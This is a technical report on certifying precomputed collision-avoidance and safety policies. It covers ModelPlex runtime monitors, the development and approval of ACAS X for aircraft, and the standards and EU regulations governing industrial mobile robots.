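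Engineers should count whole approaches rather than images. If the detector recognises the person in time in each of 300 independent approaches, they can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of approaches under similar conditions. They should also count missed people separately from false alarms, because a single accuracy figure combines the two and only missing a person can lead to an injury.

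### Monitors derived from the proof

Engineers can also check the model against reality while the robot runs. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer's method for deriving these checks from the verified model.

The proved statement has the form

$$A \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,S.$$

Here $\alpha$ is one cycle of the model, which consists of a decision by the controller and the motion that follows. The formula means that if the robot starts under conditions $A$, the safety condition $S$ holds after any number of cycles. After each real cycle, the monitor evaluates a condition derived from

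$$\langle \alpha \rangle\, (x^+ = x),$$

where $x^+$ stands for the values the robot has just observed. This is true if at least one run of the model leads from the previous values to the observed ones. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how a proof turns this formula into checks for the running robot, and cites a theorem that the resulting monitor preserves safety.

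Suppose a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s starts to brake, and the model allows for braking between 0.8 and 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, its speed should be between 1.40 and 1.42 m/s. If the measured speed is 1.46 m/s, no run of the model matches it, and the monitor raises an alarm. The floor may be slippery, or the brakes may be worn.

Unlike a Simplex switch, a ModelPlex monitor checks both a command and the motion that follows it. The monitor for the stuck belt relay in an earlier section applies the same idea to a list of outcomes. A similar check might have helped the racing car, since the corridor's dimensions were known and a scan showing a gap in the wall would not have matched them.

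Inaccurate sensors make such monitors less sensitive. If each speed reading can be wrong by 0.03 m/s, the monitor has to accept a reading of 1.46 m/s because it is compatible with good brakes. On a floor that allows braking at only 0.4 m/s², a monitor that compared each reading only with the previous one would never raise an alarm, because each difference is small enough to be a measurement error. Comparing readings half a second apart would reveal the problem, but by then the vehicle would have travelled another 70 centimetres.

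An alarm doesn't shorten the stopping distance either. At 0.4 m/s², the vehicle needs about 2.8 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s, twice the worst case in its model. If the wall is 2 metres away when braking begins, the vehicle will hit it. The monitor is more useful for faults that develop slowly. Brakes usually wear over months, and if the vehicle checks them every time it stops at a workstation, engineers can lower its speed limit or replace the brakes before the vehicle needs the full stopping distance.

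## What did it take to certify precomputed collision avoidance for aircraft?

Aviation authorities have standardised a precomputed policy and approved its use, whereas nobody has yet written a safety case for the factory vehicle. The aviation policy is used in the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft in the last minute before a possible collision. The advice comes from a table that engineers compute on the ground and the aircraft consults about once a second.

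*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, reports that an early version of the table took about 10 minutes to compute on a desktop computer. Approval has taken much longer. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded the work since 2009 and expects to issue its installation guidance for the first version in April 2027.

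### The rules it replaces

Large aircraft already carry an older system, TCAS II, whose logic engineers wrote by hand. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes its main steps. TCAS II projects the paths of both aircraft straight ahead. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it simulates a climb and a descent, assuming the pilot reacts after five seconds, and chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then selects the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

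Pilots don't always react as the rules assume. In 2002, over Überlingen, TCAS II told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. With both aircraft descending, the system did not reverse its advice, and they collided, killing 71 people. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), eight similar cases occurred in European airspace in the next five years. A later version of TCAS II added a rule for this situation. But Katz and colleagues explain that any rule change can affect collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict, so even small changes need extensive analysis.

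### How the table is filled

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state describes the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and the actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. Kochenderfer and colleagues write that an adequate model may need as many as 10 million states. The model assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and small penalties to issuing an advisory, strengthening it or reversing its direction.

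For each action $a$ in each state $s$, the table stores an expected cost $Q(s,a)$, which is the immediate cost plus the average future cost if the system chooses the best advisory from then on. *Dynamic programming* fills the table backwards in time from the moment when the aircraft would meet.

Suppose a near-collision has a penalty of 10,000 and an advisory has a penalty of 100. In a state shortly before the aircraft meet, the risk of a near-collision is 20% without an advisory. A climb advisory lowers it to 0.5%, not zero, because some pilots respond late. The expected penalty is therefore 2,000 without an advisory and 100 + 50 = 150 with one. In an earlier state, the aircraft has a 30% chance of reaching this later state and otherwise drifts clear, so waiting has an expected penalty of 0.3 × 150 = 45. An immediate advisory would certainly resolve the conflict but has a penalty of 100,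 so the best action is to wait.

If the engineers reduce the penalty for an advisory to 10, waiting has a penalty of 18 and an immediate advisory has a penalty of 10, so the system alerts at once. The policy therefore depends on how bad the engineers judge a nuisance alert to be compared with a collision. Kochenderfer and colleagues adjusted their system over six rounds of simulation and expert review.

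A wrong assumption in the model can leave a visible gap in the table. If a simplified model assumes that every pilot takes exactly five seconds to respond, its table gives no advisory in the last five seconds before a collision, because none could take effect in time. The model used for the actual table assigns some probability to a wide range of delays, so a late advisory can still be worthwhile.

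The early table occupied about 300 megabytes.

### Looking up advice with uncertain sensors

ACAS X stores the belief about the current state as a set of possible states $s_i$ with weights $w_i$, and a lookup chooses the action with the lowest weighted cost:

$$\min_a \sum_i w_i\, Q(s_i,a).$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the aircraft is slightly above the other one and a 40% chance that it is slightly below.

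| Advisory | Cost if above | Cost if below | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| climb | 150 | 900 | 450 |
| descend | 900 | 150 | 600 |
| none yet | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The system waits, but it would order a climb if it relied only on the likelier position. TCAS II uses single estimates, and Katz and colleagues attribute part of ACAS X's better performance to its handling of uncertainty.

Engineers compute the table as if the system will know the exact state from the next second on, which can make waiting look slightly better than it is. A full solution would treat the encounter as a POMDP, but that would be far harder to compute.

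### Evidence from simulations and flights

Jet transport aircraft have about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, according to Katz and colleagues, and fly a little more than 75 million hours a year. That is about one collision every nine years. It would take decades of service to show that a new system halves the rate, so the evidence has to come mainly from simulation.

Kochenderfer and colleagues used four sources of encounters:

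- radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS II had issued an alert,
- a statistical model of US airspace, which generates realistic encounters in large numbers,
- models of particular procedures, such as parallel approaches, with pilot and controller errors added,
- difficult encounters that go beyond anything on record.

They measured safety with the *risk ratio*, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. It was 0.0896 for TCAS II and 0.0480 for ACAS X, a reduction of about 46%. (The paper gives the reduction in risk as 47%, but also says that ACAS X "improves safety by 54%", which seems to be the share of the risk that remains.) The overall number of alerts fell by 40%, although not in every type of encounter:

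| Encounter | TCAS II advisories | ACAS X advisories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft vertical separation | 42,079 | 18,598 | −56% |
| 1,000 ft vertical separation | 2,023 | 444 | −78% |
| parallel approaches | 7,580 | 10,363 | +37% |

ACAS X did worse on parallel approaches because the model used to compute the table did not include them. Engineers later designed a separate version, ACAS Xo, for such operations.

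A risk ratio of 0.048 means that nearly 5% of the simulated near-collisions remain. Tumato would produce no policy if that much risk remained. Aviation authorities instead compare a new system with the one already in use. That comparison is only as good as the encounter models, so the recorded encounters matter a great deal.

Flight tests have a more limited purpose, because a few planned encounters can't measure a rare risk. For a first test in 2013, the FAA planned to run the new logic on existing TCAS II hardware with the old sensors, so that any difference in performance would come from the logic. The test was also meant to check whether the software could run on the aircraft and whether crews found the advice acceptable. A more recent document, Sagetech's *UAS BAA Call 005 Final Report*, describes three flight-test events with a prototype of the helicopter version. Ground and onboard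 radars both gave the prototype useful tracks of other aircraft. The report is a manufacturer's account of its own product.

### When is an advisory provably safe?

Simulations can miss a bad entry in a table with millions of states. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) therefore works out the states in which each advisory is safe and proves the result with a theorem prover.

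Suppose both aircraft fly level, and the system tells one to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Its pilot reacts after 5 seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of $g$. Fifteen seconds after the advisory, the aircraft has climbed about 211 feet. If it must then be at least 100 feet above the other aircraft, the advisory is safe even if the climbing aircraft starts up to 111 feet below. With 10 seconds left, it climbs only about 86 feet, so it must start at least 14 feet above.

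If $L$ stands for the states in which the current advisory will stay safe without any further advice, the theorem has the same form as the ModelPlex statement in the previous section:

$$(\mathit{init} \land L) \rightarrow [\alpha^*]\,\mathit{nocol}.$$

Here $\mathit{init}$ contains a few simple starting conditions, and $\alpha$ is one cycle in which the system keeps its advisory or issues a new one that satisfies $L$, and then the aircraft move. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains that, by the theorem, an encounter that starts in $L$ never ends in a collision. The theorem depends on assumptions, including one about the pilot's reaction time.

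Jeannin and colleagues compared these safe states with a development version of the ACAS X table and found states where its advice was not safe under their model. They worked with the ACAS X developers and repeated the comparison on a later version.

Such a conflict doesn't always mean that the aircraft would collide. The theorem requires advice that never needs to change, but ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. In some states, there may be no safe advisory. The table's advice may also carry a small risk because it was optimized to balance safety against unnecessary alerts. Simulations alone might never have revealed these conflicts, but engineers still have to examine them to find out which are real errors.

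The early models also restricted how the other aircraft could move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other aircraft makes its own decisions.

### Tables compressed into neural networks

The versions for unmanned aircraft can also advise turns, so their tables need more variables and become much larger, which is a problem for avionics with little memory. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained neural networks to approximate the table, which reduced storage by a factor of about 1,000.

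A network can give different advice from the table, even at states where the table was correct. *Reluplex* (2017) tested ten properties on a set of 45 such networks. It proved some, found counterexamples to others, and ran out of time in several cases. Each property concerned only a single decision, however, and a sequence of reasonable decisions can still lead to a collision.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) analysed whole encounters and proved that networks for simplified systems modelled on ACAS X were safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within certain bounds. With looser bounds, some encounters became potentially unsafe. The proofs therefore support compressing the policy into a neural network for those systems and bounds, but a new network would need its own proof.

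### From a table to an approved product

RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe write the performance standards. The FAA then issues a Technical Standard Order, which a manufacturer's equipment must meet to be approved. Installing the equipment in an aircraft requires further approval, and operating rules determine which systems an aircraft may carry.

The standard for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, prescribes the algorithm, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. Manufacturers therefore do not have to design their own logic and show that it is safe. Kochenderfer and colleagues expected the table to make updates easier, because engineers could upload a new table without changing the code.

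*Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023) describes how the FAA classifies failures of ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft. A missing or incorrect advisory is classified as "hazardous", and a false alarm as "major", one level lower. Software whose failure could cause a missing or incorrect advisory without warning the crew must meet Level B of the software standard DO-178C, the second strictest of five levels. The FAA allows a higher probability of failure than usual at this level because pilots also look out for traffic and controllers keep aircraft apart.

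Two aircraft collided over Brazil in 2006. One crew had not realised that its transponder and TCAS were not working, so neither aircraft received an advisory. Maggard reports that some applicants still rated this kind of unnoticed failure as minor or as having no effect on safety.

The versions have reached different stages:

| Version | Intended for | Performance standard | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
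| Xa | large aircraft | 2018, revised 2023 | Europe has allowed it since March 2025; FAA installation guidance due April 2027 |
| Xo | special operations, as an option for Xa | same as Xa | Europe has allowed it since March 2025, but had no operating rules for it in April 2025 |
| Xu | unmanned aircraft | 2020 | FAA equipment order signed February 2026; no European approval by April 2025 |
| sXu | small unmanned aircraft | 2022, US only | no European approval by April 2025 |
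| Xr | helicopters | draft | still in development in June 2026 |
| Xp | light aircraft | none | possible future version |

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* lets large aeroplanes carry either ACAS Xa or the latest TCAS II, but its carriage requirement does not apply to unmanned aircraft. By September 2023, no manufacturer had applied for approval under the FAA's first order for ACAS Xa, and in April 2025 EUROCONTROL still considered it unclear when the first equipped aircraft would fly in Europe.

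The FAA (2026) signed its equipment order for ACAS Xu more than five years after the standard appeared. In its June status report, the FAA (2026) expected the accompanying guidance in June 2028. It also postponed the date for ACAS Xa from January 2027, given in the March report, to April 2027.

EUROCAE released the draft standard for ACAS Xr, the collision avoidance system for helicopters, for comment in March 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-354*, 2026). The NTSB, the US accident investigator, has recommended that the FAA require ACAS Xr on all helicopters in the airspace around the busiest US airports once the standard is published.

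Even ACAS Xa, the oldest version, is still changing. It gives no avoidance advice below 900 feet on approach or 1,100 feet on departure. In *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop*, Rorie and Sadler (2026) asked 12 pilots about lowering those limits to 500 feet on approach and 400 feet on departure.

### What robots can and cannot borrow

ACAS X has a much narrower task than the factory policy. It intervenes only when a collision seems near, much like a Simplex switch, and does not fly the aircraft to its destination. Controllers and flight rules usually separate aircraft long before that point. A warehouse robot may have no such outer layers of protection, but unlike an airliner in flight, it can stop.

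Aircraft also carry transponders that report their altitude, and two equipped aircraft exchange messages so that they don't both climb. If they choose incompatible directions at the same moment, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice. Robots in one fleet could use a similar rule, but people carry no transponders, so the robots have to detect them with their own sensors.

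Aviation's encounter data would be harder for robot manufacturers to match. Aviation has recorded encounters for decades, in airspace with common rules, and thousands of aircraft can use the resulting table. A robot manufacturer can record near misses too, but a table based on one warehouse may be wrong for another. Manufacturers would still benefit from replaying the recordings against every new version of a policy and checking the table against separately proven safe states.

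ACAS sXu is designed for small drones that have to avoid other air traffic. A drone that inspects warehouse shelves has to avoid racks, people and forklifts, so it would need a new model, new data and probably different manoeuvres.

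## What must a manufacturer show before a mobile robot may be used?

Unlike an aircraft, a wheeled robot can stop almost anywhere, so assessors of industrial mobile robots mainly want to know whether the robot will detect a person in its path and brake in time. They care much less about how it chose the path.

### The protective stop

Most industrial mobile robots carry a laser scanner that monitors a *protective field*, an area of floor in front of the robot. When something enters the field, the scanner signals a safety controller, which cuts power to the drive and applies the brakes. This chain from sensor to brake is a *safety function*, and its parts must be far more reliable than ordinary electronics.

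Two standards define levels of reliability for safety functions. ISO 13849, written for machinery, has five *performance levels*, from a (the lowest) to e. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*. Under ISO 13849, engineers can find the required level by asking whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. A heavy vehicle can injure someone seriously and works near people all day, but a person can usually step out of the way of a vehicle moving at walking pace. These answers lead to level d, which requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. Safety integrity level 2 has the same limit.

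A fleet of 50 vehicles that each run 4,000 hours a year reaches a million hours in five years. At the limit, one protective stop in the fleet would fail dangerously in that time. The failure would injure someone only if a person got in the way before anyone noticed the fault.

Engineers calculate such a rate from failure data for the components and from how they work together, because no manufacturer could measure it with test drives. At level d they usually provide two independent channels, so that a single fault can't disable the stop, and automatic tests that find the first fault before a second one occurs. Software doesn't wear out, so the standards prescribe how engineers specify, write and test it. IEC 61508 recommends formal proof, among other techniques, at higher levels, so a proof about a policy would help support the manufacturer's case.

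### Why the route planner can stay uncertified

The vehicle in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 1.425 metres to stop from 1.5 m/s, and its engineers set the protective field to 1.7 metres. Suppose a programming error in the route planner sends it at full speed down an aisle where a worker is kneeling. When the worker is 1.7 metres away, the scanner triggers a stop that cuts power to the drive. The vehicle comes to rest just over a quarter of a metre from the worker, even though the planner is still commanding full speed.

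This works only if the planner can't interfere with the stop. If the planner could make the vehicle drive at 2 m/s, the stopping distance would be 2.4 metres and the vehicle would hit the worker. A safety-rated speed monitor therefore has to trigger the stop above 1.5 m/s as well. The brakes, the maximum load and the steepest permitted slope also affect the stopping distance, so they are part of the assessment. The planner is outside the assessment, so the manufacturer can change it every week. The design is in effect a Simplex architecture with full braking as the verified controller.

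The stop doesn't protect someone who steps out from behind a shelf 1 metre ahead. A planner that slows the robot down before blind corners would reduce this risk, but this doesn't count in the assessment of the protective stop.

### When safety depends on the policy

The scanner does not protect against the factory vehicle's main hazard, a belt that runs in the corridor. A manufacturer could control this hazard in two ways.

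The first is an interlock. Each workstation gets a coded marker, and a safety-rated reader on the vehicle lets power reach the belt motor only when it detects one. The belt will therefore not run in the corridor, whatever errors the policy contains.

The second is to rely on the policy. The safety function then includes everything between the sensors and the belt motor: the location software, the belt sensor, the computer, the table and the relay. Their dangerous failure rates add up. The workpieces are small, so an injury would probably be slight, and level b might be enough. Level b allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. If the location software reports "workstation 2" in the corridor once in 10,000 hours, the vehicle's dangerous failure rate is ten times that limit, even if the table has no errors.

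A proof addresses errors in the table, which were already the easiest to find. The expensive part is a location estimate that meets the required level. An interlock avoids that expense, which is probably the main reason manufacturers have had little incentive to certify a policy. They would have more incentive if no simple switch could control the hazard, or if the machine weren't safe when it stopped.

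### Standards for mobile robots

Machine safety standards are either general (type A, such as ISO 12100), about one aspect of safety (type B, such as ISO 13849), or about one kind of machine (type C). A type C standard saves the manufacturer work because it lists the machine's typical hazards and often sets the level required for each safety function.

ISO 3691-4 is the type C standard for driverless industrial trucks, a category that includes most robots that carry goods in factories and warehouses. Its second edition, published in 2023, requires level d for detecting people. It also covers site preparation, because a scanner can't compensate for an aisle so narrow that the vehicle could trap someone against a rack.

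The American counterpart is ANSI/A3 R15.08, a voluntary series from the Association for Advancing Automation (A3). Part 1 (2020) is for manufacturers, and Part 2 (2023) is for the companies that install the robots. Part 3, the last, covers users' responsibilities in daily operation, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026).

Part 3 matters for precomputed policies because the user, not the manufacturer, moves the shelves, changes the workpieces and polishes the floor. Any of these can make the model wrong without changing the table. If the vehicle carries a robot arm, the manufacturer also has to consider ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, revised in 2025.

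### The European machinery regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 from 20 January 2027. It covers companies that build robots for their own use as well as those that sell them. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, meet a list of essential health and safety requirements, document how the robot meets them, and sign a declaration before attaching the CE mark. A machine that follows a *harmonised standard*, one whose reference the EU has published for this purpose, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

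The regulation introduces the term *autonomous mobile machinery* for machines whose essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. Several of its requirements would affect the factory vehicle:

| Requirement | Consequence for the factory vehicle |
|---|---|
| The machine works in an enclosed zone, detects people and obstacles, or both | It shares the floor with people, so it needs detection |
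| No piece that the machine holds may fall or fly off | The belt rule covers part of this |
| The trip to an automatic charger must not cause collisions | It needs the same protection on the way to the charger as during a delivery |
| A steering failure must not affect safety | The protective stop has to work whichever way the wheels point |
| The instructions describe the intended travel areas, working areas and danger zones | The manufacturer has to write down the operating domain |
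| The machine keeps a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload | A new table is a new version if safety depends on it |

Where relevant, the machine must also have a *supervisory function* that lets a person monitor it remotely, stop or restart it, and send it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is off. The function must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, including impending ones.

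A fixed policy can't do this by itself, as the stuck belt relay example showed. So a manufacturer who followed Vermaelen and Holvoet in dropping runtime verification would probably have to restore some of it to meet this requirement.

Uploading a new policy can also change who is legally responsible. Suppose a factory owner installs a faster policy that the manufacturer had not planned for, and the higher speed requires an additional scanner and changes to the safety controller. This is a *substantial modification*, so the owner takes on the manufacturer's obligations for the affected parts. A new policy that only changes the order of deliveries would not shift responsibility.

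### Does a fixed policy need a third party?

For most machines, manufacturers do the assessment themselves. Annex I of the regulation lists the exceptions, and mobile robots as such are not among them. Products in Part A of the annex always need a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Products in Part B need one unless the manufacturer has followed harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

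Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and the same kind of system when a manufacturer builds it into a machine. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term could mean software that keeps adapting after the sale, or any software produced by machine learning, since such software evolved during training. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, by the testing and certification company Intertek, favours a fairly wide reading, under which even a pre-trained model may qualify if it behaves adaptively in operation.

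Tumato's table falls outside the rule on either reading. A constraint solver computed it without machine learning from rules that engineers wrote, and the table doesn't change while the vehicle runs. If engineers replace the table, they are the ones changing the behaviour.

The rules are less clear for other policies that behave in much the same way. He and colleagues' navigation policy is also fixed, but it is a trained neural network, so on the widest reading it would need assessment by a notified body if the robot's safety depended on it. The same would apply to a network trained to imitate Tumato's table, even if it gave the same answer in all 32 states. An MDP whose probabilities come from recorded trips is harder to classify, because it isn't obvious when estimating probabilities from data counts as machine learning.

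The regulation leads to roughly these routes:

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| mobile robot with a fixed policy and no machine learning in its safety functions | the manufacturer |
| laser scanner sold as a device for detecting people | the manufacturer if harmonised standards cover it fully, otherwise a notified body |
| safety controller sold as a logic unit | the same as for the scanner |
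| fixed policy sold separately as safety software | probably the manufacturer, unless it counts as a logic unit |
| person detector that keeps learning in use, with a safety function | a notified body |
| person detector trained once and then frozen, with a safety function | a notified body on the wide reading |

The last row may affect many more robots than any rule about policies. If a policy table prescribes "stop" whenever a person is near, and a trained network decides whether a person is near, the safety function includes the network. The manufacturer may then need a notified body for the network, even though the policy table does not require one.

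A notified body can examine a sample of the product and its design, audit the manufacturer's quality system, or inspect each unit. Examining a sample suits a robot in series production, and inspecting each unit suits a single machine built for one factory.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act was originally meant to apply directly to safety components in machinery. In July 2026 the EU amended it with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved machinery to a different section of the Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machines. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

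EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than abolish them. Manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. EUROGIP adds that the outcome depends on what the Commission writes.

Ståhl and Romani (2026) are less confident. Their paper for the European Trade Union Confederation, *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, describes a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani object that until 2028 the machinery regulation will have no equivalent of the AI Act's rules on matters such as data governance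 and bias.

They are right about data governance, but the machinery regulation does contain some relevant requirements. From January 2027, a braking system with self-evolving behaviour will need assessment by a notified body, and it must record data on its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. The data are only for demonstrating conformity to an authority that requests them, so the driver or a safety representative would still have no access to them. The AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products also start only in August 2028, so some of the delay would have occurred even if machinery had remained subject to them.

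Until there are harmonised standards for the Commission's requirements, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it concerns quality management. Ståhl and Romani also object that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace one that is missing.

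A fixed policy probably falls outside these requirements. Locherer and colleagues explain that a safety component counts as high-risk only if the applicable product law also requires a third-party assessment, and it seems not to require one for Tumato's table. The table might still legally count as AI. The amended Act lists types of AI to classify the expertise of notified bodies, and one entry covers systems based on "search and optimisation", which describes a constraint solver quite well. But engineers run the solver beforehand, and the vehicle carries only its results. The list doesn't make clear whether looking up an entry in a table counts as using AI.

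### Assessing components that learned their task

Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for the sensor manufacturer ifm electronic, report that notified bodies have no accepted systematic method for assessing AI-based safety components, although they have one for conventional software. They also mention a possible shortage of notified bodies qualified for this work.

Assessors conventionally trace each requirement to the part of the system that fulfils it, but nobody can point to the part of a trained network that recognises a kneeling person. Standard tests are also less informative for trained networks. A test may require a sensor to detect a black cylinder that stands in for a person, and a network could learn to recognise the cylinder without getting better at recognising people.

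Locherer and colleagues propose that manufacturers submit an assurance argument, or safety case, like the one in the SACE guidance. They say it should have precise claims, models and assumptions that an assessor can check, a rigorous chain of evidence, and a development process with reusable tools. Neither the machinery regulation nor the AI Act requires such an argument. The proposal is conceptual, and Locherer and colleagues acknowledge that smaller companies may struggle with the cost.

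A precomputed policy would do well on the first two points. Its table specifies exactly what the robot does in each state, and the list of outcomes records what the engineers assumed. The perception software that supplies the state would still have the difficulties Locherer and colleagues describe.

They also want manufacturers to monitor the argument after the sale. In their example, missing a person in five successive images shows that a claim about the detector no longer holds. To count such misses, the robot needs a second way to detect people, such as a laser scanner. At ten images a second, a vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s would travel 75 centimetres during the five images, so the count is much more useful for deciding whether to recall the software than for protecting the person in front of the vehicle.

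### Evidence from fleets in service

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) specifies a separate component for this purpose, an "Independent Conformance Monitor", in eleven requirements, each with a test that a third party can carry out. The reason is partly legal. Under the EU's new product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered. A manufacturer without records of how the robot behaved could therefore be in a weak position after an accident.

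The specification derives three limits on what the monitor can do. One is that it responds too slowly to take part in any safety reaction, so it can't replace the protective stop. Another is that its calibration determines the smallest deviation it can detect. For example, if the factory vehicle's speed sensor reads 2% low, averaging a thousand readings removes the noise but not the 2% error, so when the monitor records 1.50 m/s, the vehicle is moving at about 1.53 m/s.

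The third limit is that the monitor may store a wrong baseline at start-up. For example, it might measure the belt motor's current just after switch-on and store it as the normal value for a stopped belt. If the current is unusually high at that moment, the monitor may register a running belt as stopped from then on, and the record will show the vehicle obeying its rules even when it breaks them.

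The specification comes without empirical validation, so it is not evidence that such monitoring works. A fixed policy would make monitoring easier because it prescribes exactly one action for each recorded state. An auditor could compare a year of records with the table and find every deviation, but would not detect incorrect states in the records.

### Robots that have to balance

A humanoid robot falls over if a protective stop cuts power to its motors. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it can hit anyone within about 1.7 metres of its feet, including someone the stop was meant to protect.

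*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* notes that no published type C standard covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, although companies are already bringing them into factories. ISO began work on one, ISO 25785-1, in 2025. Until one is published, a manufacturer has to work from the general standards and must itself justify the level for each safety function.

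A balancing robot needs its controller to reach a safe position, so the assessment must include the controller. The manufacturer would have to show that from every state the robot may enter, it can still regain its balance, sit down or lower itself without hitting anyone. This means computing a safe region and a backup policy, so the methods behind precomputed policies may matter more here than for wheeled vehicles. However, a balancing robot has many joints, and the full calculation would be far too large to do on a grid.

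### Has anyone certified a ground robot on the strength of its policy?

Public records are poorly suited to showing whether a manufacturer has based part of its safety argument on a precomputed table. A manufacturer that carries out the assessment alone signs a declaration that the machine meets the requirements and keeps the evidence in a technical file. Authorities can ask for the file, but they must protect the trade secrets in it. A company could therefore have used such a table without anyone outside knowing. To find out, an investigator would need to search published certificates and get manufacturers and notified bodies to cooperate.

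The research literature is not much help either, because most of the robots it describes are experimental. The machinery regulation exempts machines built specially for temporary research use in laboratories, so researchers often have no reason to seek a certificate.

For ACAS X, the standards bodies published a common design and regulators approved equipment against it. ISO 3691-4 and R15.08 don't supply a ready-made policy for mobile robots, so a manufacturer that wanted its policy to count as a safety function would have to make the case for its own model, sensors and site.
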